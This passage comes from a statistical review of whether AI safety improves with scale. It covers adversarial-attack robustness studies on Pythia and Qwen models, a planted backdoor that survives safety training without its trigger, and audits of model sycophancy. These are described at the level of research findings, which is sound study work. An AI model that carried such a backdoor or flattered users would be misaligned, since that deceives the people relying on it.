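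Held and colleagues also compare each cluster with self-improvement. Their relative scaling law describes the ratio of two error measures as

G(C) = γC^Δβ,

where C is compute, γ sets the initial gap, and the sign of Δβ determines whether the gap widens or narrows. They interpret this sign only if a bootstrap test finds it significant at the 5% level. Scheming and incorrigibility became less likely relative to self-improvement on all three datasets. For scheming, this was mainly because self-improvement became more likely, since scheming itself hardly changed. Like a straight line, a power law can't reveal a dip.

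A decline test would need a score and a standard error at each compute budget. Held and colleagues plot the scores but give only the slopes as numbers. But they have released all 255 models, so anyone could score them again and run the test on each cluster. The series for each dataset would include one run per budget rather than all 85 of its runs, and the result would depend on how those runs were chosen.

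Suppose five candidates at one budget are equally good, so luck decides which has the lowest prediction error, and this luck has a correlation of 0.5 with the luck in the safety score. The best of five normal draws averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected model's safety score would be too high by an average of 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 seed standard deviations. D would not change if every budget had the same bias. But if one budget had three candidates and the next had nine, the bias would grow from 0.42 to 0.74 standard deviations, which could hide a small decline.

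The remedy is to retrain the selected combinations with new seeds and score only the new models. The rejected candidates can still provide a rough estimate of the noise between runs. Models with the same budget and similar sizes should have similar true scores, so the scatter of their measured scores around a smooth curve reflects that noise.

Detecting such small slopes also requires great precision. With five budgets, the flatness test has 80% power when scores rise evenly by a total of about four standard errors. Detecting a total rise of 0.8 points would therefore require standard errors of about 0.2 points. Showing a rise at every step would require standard errors of about 0.04 points.

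### Resistance to attack

The results for deliberate attacks are less consistent. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the versions they used. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion or so tokens (word fragments). Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so compute is proportional to model size and ranges from about 1.4 × 10^19 to 2.1 × 10^22 FLOPs.

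Howe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on six classification tasks, such as detecting spam or choosing the less harmful of two replies. They then added short strings of text designed to make the model answer wrongly. The attack success rate is the percentage of examples the model classified correctly before the attack but wrongly after it, and the safety score is 100 minus that rate. They repeated the experiment with at least three seeds per model size and plotted the median and the range.

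On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, model size made no apparent difference. Five models from the newer Qwen2.5 family gave similarly mixed results on four of the tasks. Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

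The exception was a test of whether Qwen2.5 chat models, which do have safety training, refuse harmful requests. Robustness rose with every increase in size. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example in safety training. They base their claim of a monotone relationship on a plot of five scores with 95% intervals, not on a minimum test.

The measure also leaves out part of the difference between these models because it counts only requests that a model refused before the attack. The smallest model refused 55.6% of requests and the largest refused 98.1%. If an attack succeeded on 20% of those refused requests for both models, their robustness scores would be equal, but the smallest model would refuse only 44% of all requests under attack, compared with 78% for the largest.

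Three seeds at each of ten sizes would give a variance estimate with 20 degrees of freedom, if the noise is equal at every size. When one inequality binds, the conditional decline test could then use a threshold of 4.35, not far above the 3.84 for known noise. The results for each seed would be enough to run the test on all six Pythia tasks.

However, these seeds repeat only the fine-tuning. Each size still has only one pretrained model, so the decline test would apply to those ten models and wouldn't support a claim about compute. To support one, a researcher could fine-tune the repeated pretraining runs in PolyPythias, though these cover only the smaller sizes.

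Howe and colleagues also trained the classifiers on attacked examples, which made models of every size much more robust. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall because each example takes more compute to process. At every size, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's compute favored the attacker. That advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse if the trend continues.

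### The cost of correcting a model

A model that starts out less safe may still be easy to correct. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* therefore measures the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety target. For each risk r, the paper describes this burden as

B_r(N) = a_r N^α_r,

where N is the size or capability of the model. It compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to N. If α_r is less than 1, safety takes up a shrinking share of the budget as models grow. If α_r is greater than 1, the share grows, which the paper calls alignment debt.

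A single exponent can be misleading when the costs of correcting several risks add up. Suppose correcting one risk costs N^0.5 and correcting another costs 0.01 × N^1.5. For models of size 1, 10 and 100, the total costs are 1.01, 3.48 and 20. A straight line fitted to their logarithms has a slope of 0.65, which is below 1, so scaling seems to help. At size 10,000, the line predicts a cost of about 360, but the true cost is 10,100. The paper proves that for any sum of power laws with different exponents, the logarithm of the total is convex in the logarithm of size, so a line fitted to small models underestimates the cost for large ones. A convexity test could check whether real costs have that shape.

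The paper first applies the framework to the Pythia data from Howe and colleagues, using a preregistered analysis plan. For the spam task, it uses eight model sizes with two seeds each. The compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew with model size as N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. But size alone may not explain this result, because the number of training rounds also fell from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87.

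For the second study, Jeremy Canale trained small add-ons to correct Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The recipe was the same at all seven sizes, with three seeds at each size except the largest, which had one. Canale registered the code, the targets and a decision rule before scoring any model on the test questions. Under this rule, scaling helps if the whole interval for the exponent is below 0.9, safety keeps pace if the whole interval is between 0.9 and 1.1, and there is alignment debt if the whole interval is above 1.1. Otherwise, the result is undetermined.

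| Risk | Rate before correction, by size | Exponent of compute cost | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Falls from 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions, such as seeking power | 37% to 48%, no trend | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreement with the user's stated opinion | Rises from 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

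*The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses.*

For agreement with the user, a fit to the six smaller model sizes predicted that the model with 72 billion parameters would need fewer training examples than it did. The single run at that size needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples to reach the target and stay there, which looked like a sharp worsening. Canale then added two more seeds, and both needed only 128 to 256 examples, much like the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the jump was specific to one seed. With all three seeds, the exponent fell to 0.83 and was still undetermined. The paper keeps the original analysis as its main result and reports the new one beside it, so readers can see which runs were added after the prediction failed.

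The two favourable results also have weaknesses. For false answers, the target rate was 10% and the largest model started at 12%, so it needed little correction. When the target was instead half of each model's starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured the same way, and the result became undetermined. For risky dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 across all model sizes but 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters. A registered test found that the cost curve bends upwards (p = 0.003), as a sum of several power laws would.

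Canale registered a replication on five Qwen3 models, and both results were again "scaling helps". The dispositions result depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during training to meet the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20).

A fourth test planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour at all five sizes tested, using 128 to 256 examples. Without the trigger, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples at every size except 3 billion parameters. Safety therefore rose and then fell with size in these results, but with only one seed per size, the exception at 3 billion could be luck, like the jump at 72 billion.

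With repeated runs at most model sizes, these data would support a test for decline or convexity in the logarithm of the compute needed to reach the target. The standard critical values would not apply, because the study evaluated models only at intervals. The compute for each run is known only to lie between two checkpoints, often a factor of two apart, and some runs never reached the target. An analyst would have to use the likelihood of those ranges and simulate the whole procedure to find a critical value.

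### A decline test on published figures

For agreement with the user, the published rates before correction are enough to run a decline test. As safety scores, 61% and 96% become 39 for the smallest model and 4 for the largest. *The calculation below is new and does not come from the paper.*

Any never-falling fit to all seven scores is also a never-falling fit to the first and last, so D for the whole series is at least as large as D for those two scores alone, whatever the five middle scores are.

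The test had 2,000 items, but they came from only 55 questions, which the study repeated with different user profiles. A cautious assumption is that a model gives the same answer to every version of a question, so that there are effectively only 55 answers. If each question has equally many versions, the squared standard errors, in squared percentage points, are

s_1² = 61 × 39/55 = 43.25,  s_7² = 96 × 4/55 = 6.98.

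The score falls by 35 points, so

D ≥ 35²/(43.25 + 6.98) = 24.4.

With seven runs, D has at most six degrees of freedom, for which the 95th percentile is 12.59. This threshold is safe even if the errors are unequal or correlated. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that safety never falls across these seven models, with a p-value below 0.001. The normal approximation is rough for 55 answers at a rate of 96%, but D is almost twice the threshold. If all 2,000 items were independent, the lower limit on D would be 887.

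The result also holds with some noise between training runs. With a seed standard deviation of 3 points, D would still be at least 18.0, and it would stay above the threshold for any seed standard deviation up to about 4.8 points. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the Qwen2.5 models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings.

Some of the decline could come from larger models being better at connecting the user's opinion with the question, without any change in how readily they defer to users. A model that ignored the opinion would match it about half the time and score 50. The smallest model scored fairly close to that, perhaps because it often failed to make the connection. Most of the increase in agreement came from political questions. On two other sets of questions, agreement was already near its maximum in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

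In the same seven models, the safety score for false answers rose from 47 to 88. An overall score that weighted the two tests equally would rise only from 43 for the smallest model to 46 for the largest, hiding both changes.

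## Do comparisons of released models isolate the effect of compute?

Controlled series are expensive, so much of the evidence on safety and scale comes from models that companies have already released. Besides compute, these models differ in their training data, their rules about which requests to refuse, and the effort their developers put into safety training. Newer models are usually trained with both more compute and newer safety methods, so either could explain a higher score.

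The compute figures are uncertain too. For many open models, researchers must estimate compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. These estimates leave out most safety training, which happens after pretraining. A test of whether scores never fall as compute rises uses only the order of the models by compute, but errors in the estimates can change that order. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, two models whose estimates differ by less than a factor of four could belong in either order.

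### How pooling can reverse a trend

Suppose developer A releases three models. Later, developer B releases three more, with more compute and much better safety training.

| Model | Compute | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 62 |
| A2 | 10 | 60 |
| A3 | 100 | 58 |
| B1 | 100 | 82 |
| B2 | 1,000 | 80 |
| B3 | 10,000 | 78 |

*Invented data.*

Within each family, safety falls by 2 points with every tenfold increase in compute, but the best-fitting line through all six models rises by 5.2 points. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, this slope is more than eight standard errors above zero, even though it has the wrong sign for both families. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because the families differ in something besides compute that affects their scores. A3 and B1 used the same amount of compute, but their scores are 24 points apart.

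Pooling the families does not make the decline test better at detecting the problem. Averaging A3 and B1 gives the series 62, 60, 70, 80 and 78, for which D is only 1.0.

The remedy is to compare models only within their own family. In a regression, giving each family its own intercept yields a slope of −2, with a standard error of 1. In a decline test, the null hypothesis becomes that safety never falls within either family, and the statistic is the sum of the two families' D values, 2 + 2 = 4. Combining the weights for two three-run series gives a critical value of about 7.1, so the test doesn't reject (p = 0.19). With four times as many questions and the same scores, the total would be 16, and the test would reject.

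Comparing models within a family removes the differences between developers, but models from one developer can still differ in ways other than compute. For example, a company may train its small model partly on the large one's answers, or give its flagship model extra safety training.

### What a high correlation leaves open

The best-known comparison of this kind is now mainly of historical interest because its newest models date from 2024. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chat models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Falcon. They had compute estimates for 21 of the models and calculated the Spearman correlation between compute and the score on each safety benchmark.

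| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 91.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 83.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 81.6% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 34.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to bypass its safety training | −15.2% |
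| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −91.1% |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Ren and colleagues argue that about half of the benchmarks they tested largely measure general capability, which also rises with compute. They call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety. Safety scores fell with compute on the sycophancy test and on all three parts of WMDP, which covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

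Even the highest of these correlations says little about single steps. Suppose 21 models are in perfect order, except that ten pairs of neighbours have swapped places. The score then falls at ten of the 20 steps, but the correlation is still

1 − 6 × 20/(21 × 440) = 0.987,

which is higher than any in the table. A correlation of 0.82, close to the figure for TruthfulQA, could come from a single model that is 16 places too low while the other 20 are in perfect order.

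The effective sample is also smaller than 26, because eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen1.5, and models from one family share much of their data and safety training. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models come from 31 families, resample whole families when they calculate confidence intervals. This accounts for the similarity within families, but it doesn't remove confounding. If every newer family had both more compute and better safety training, the correlation would be high in almost every resample.

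### Same size, different training

More recent work has the same difficulty. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, asked language models to plan tasks for robots. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a closed drawer is safe. A plan is feasible if it achieves the goal, and safe if it also avoids every danger. A program checks both, so there is no grader noise.

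Among 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, the share of feasible plans rose by 26.8 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, and the share of safe plans rose by 12.0 percentage points. Safety therefore rose 0.45 times as fast as feasibility, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.55.

The 18 models include several generations of Llama and Qwen, along with two versions of a DeepSeek model. Some of them reason at length before answering and others don't. Models of the same size can therefore have very different scores:

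- Three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters produced safe plans for 4.6%, 6.4% and 8.7% of tasks.
- DeepSeek's model with 671 billion parameters scored 19.0% without extended reasoning and 56.3% with it. According to the fitted line, a gain that large would take a more than thousandfold increase in size.
- Extended reasoning had the opposite effect on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, whose score fell from 8.2% to 3.3%.

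The interval for the ratio reflects the scatter among these 18 models. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed only a model's size.

Zhang and colleagues measure a model's size by counting all of its parameters, but some models use only a fraction of them for each token. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters and uses 35 billion for each token, so training it takes about half as much compute per token as training a Llama model that uses all 70 billion of its parameters. Ordering the models by compute instead of size could therefore give a different sequence.

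Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than scale for avoiding danger. They measure danger avoidance separately as "safety intention", the share of plans that avoid danger whether or not the plans would work. Safety intention was between 38% and 57% for the open models, and between 71% and 81% for three proprietary reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. If the trend among the open models continued, a model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match the best of the proprietary ones. The companies disclose too little about their training to show what caused the gap.

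### Thousands of answers from a few models

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compares larger and smaller models from a single developer. The audit collected 8,830 answers from eight Gemini models to 350 prompts that invite flattery or agreement with false claims. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the eight models. It rated answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic.

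| Generation | Pro (larger) | Flash (smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.53 |

*Mean sycophancy, so lower is safer.*

The larger tier was more sycophantic than the smaller one in generation 2.5 and slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0. Both differences are significant at p < 0.001, which is evidence that they are larger than the noise in sampling answers would explain. But the p-values apply only to the particular models compared, so they aren't evidence that size caused the differences.

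An effect of size, like an effect of compute, has to be judged against how much models of the same size vary. The generation 2.5 comparison includes only one Pro model and one Flash model, so it can't show that variation, however many answers the audit collects.

The generation 3.0 figures give a rough idea of how large the variation could be. The Pro score combines two variants, which scored 1.42 and 1.50. They differ by 0.08, more than the gap of about 0.06 between Pro and Flash. If these variants were a random sample of possible Pro models, the estimated standard deviation of Pro scores would be 0.057. If Flash scores varied as much, the gap between Pro and Flash would have a standard error of 0.07, so the gap would be only about 0.9 standard errors wide. With one degree of freedom, it would have to be 6.3 standard errors wide to be significant.

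Keough also reports that the answers are not independent, because every model answered the same prompts. Answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.171, so the 8,830 answers carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published standard errors are about 2.3 times too small. Correcting for this correlation improves the estimate of answer noise but doesn't measure the variation between models.

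Which tier is more sycophantic in generation 3.0 also depends on the mix of prompts. When users demanded praise for their intelligence or abilities, and the models had no protective instructions, the two Pro variants scored 3.19 and 3.29, while Flash scored 2.64. On these prompts, the larger tier was more sycophantic in both generations.

### What it can mean for safety to rise

The robot planning results depend heavily on how safety is defined. Zhang and colleagues score safety as the share of tasks for which a model produces a plan that is both feasible and safe. A model that can't plan scores zero, even though a robot following its plans might never complete a dangerous task. As models get better at planning, they produce more safe plans, but they can also produce more dangerous plans that work.

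The three Llama 3.1 models are the closest thing to a series in these data.

| Parameters | Feasible and safe | Feasible but dangerous | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.1% | 2.8% | 45.9% |
| 70 billion | 8.7% | 13.0% | 55.7% |
| 405 billion | 21.6% | 30.9% | 52.0% |

The paper doesn't apply a minimum test to these models, but it reports enough figures to do so. With 1,044 tasks, and assuming independent errors, the share of safe plans rises by 8.2 and 8.4 standard errors at the two steps, and the share of dangerous plans rises by 8.8 and 10.1. All four increases are far above the threshold of 1.645, so the test establishes that both shares rise at every step for these three models. Across all 18 models, the fitted slopes imply that the share of dangerous plans rose by 26.8 − 12.0 = 14.8 points with every tenfold increase in size, faster than the share of safe plans.

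Safety intention follows a third pattern, rising and then falling. For the fall from 55.7% to 52.0%, D is 2.9, below the critical value of 4.58 for three runs. However, the models all planned the same tasks, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation were above about 0.37, D would exceed the critical value. Checking this requires the results for individual tasks.

Benchmarks with the same label can also rank models differently. Desai and colleagues found that, for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between two such benchmarks' model rankings were close to zero or negative. If two benchmarks put the models in a series in different orders, scores can't rise at every step on both. Anyone claiming that "refusal improves with compute" therefore has to name the benchmark.

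Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several dimensions, so benchmarks can correlate weakly without being bad. But some of the disagreement comes from test format. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label. Some benchmarks also seem to measure something other than their label. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

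Other safety goals conflict with each other. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, which measure whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. A developer could make refusal scores rise throughout a series of models by making each one more cautious than the last, but the models would probably also refuse more harmless requests.

The choice of metric can determine the trend, even for a single concept. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores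 better only because it is more accurate. For the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

### Testing many benchmarks

With so many benchmarks available, some will appear to show a trend by chance. Desai and colleagues' collection includes 39 safety benchmarks. Suppose compute has no effect on any of them, and a developer runs a separate test on each with a 5% false-rejection rate. On average, about two tests will reject. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

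1 − 0.95³⁹ = 86%.

The developer could then publish the most striking result and leave out the other 38. If that result had a p-value of 0.01, readers would think it strong evidence, because they couldn't correct for tests they didn't know about. But even if there were no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value that small among 39 independent tests is 32%.

Selective reporting can also mislead when scores contain no noise. Some BBQ questions contain enough information to answer them, and others don't. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the first kind had a correlation of 77% with general capability, while scores on the second had a correlation of −37%. A developer who reported only the first kind could truthfully say that the score improves as models become more capable. Neither a larger sample of questions nor a correction for multiple tests would fix this problem. Desai and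 colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

The best protection is to choose one main benchmark, the models, their order and the test before seeing any scores. The test can then use the full 5% significance level. If the developer wants several main benchmarks, it can apply the Bonferroni correction described earlier for individual steps, but real declines are easier to detect with fewer benchmarks. In the running example, the refined decline test needs a drop of 7.0 points for 80% power if the other steps are steep. The required drop rises to 8.4 points with three benchmarks and 10.9 with all 39.

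A less strict alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most

(its position/m) × 5%,

then rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. For five benchmarks with p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.30, this method rejects four null hypotheses, while Holm's method rejects only the first. It suits a developer looking for benchmarks to investigate further, who can accept a few false leads. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but refusal and over-refusal scores tend to move in opposite directions. A version that is valid under any dependence divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 4.3 for 39 benchmarks.

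A claim that safety rises on every benchmark in a list needs no correction for multiple comparisons, for the same reason that the minimum test for steps needs none. But the claim is hard to establish, especially if the list includes both refusal and over-refusal.

None of these methods can separate the effect of compute from that of the training method. Keough applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to eight main tests, and all remained significant. The largest adjusted p-value, about 0.0004, was for the comparison of Pro and Flash in generation 3.0. The correction accounts for the number of tests, but that comparison still includes only three models.
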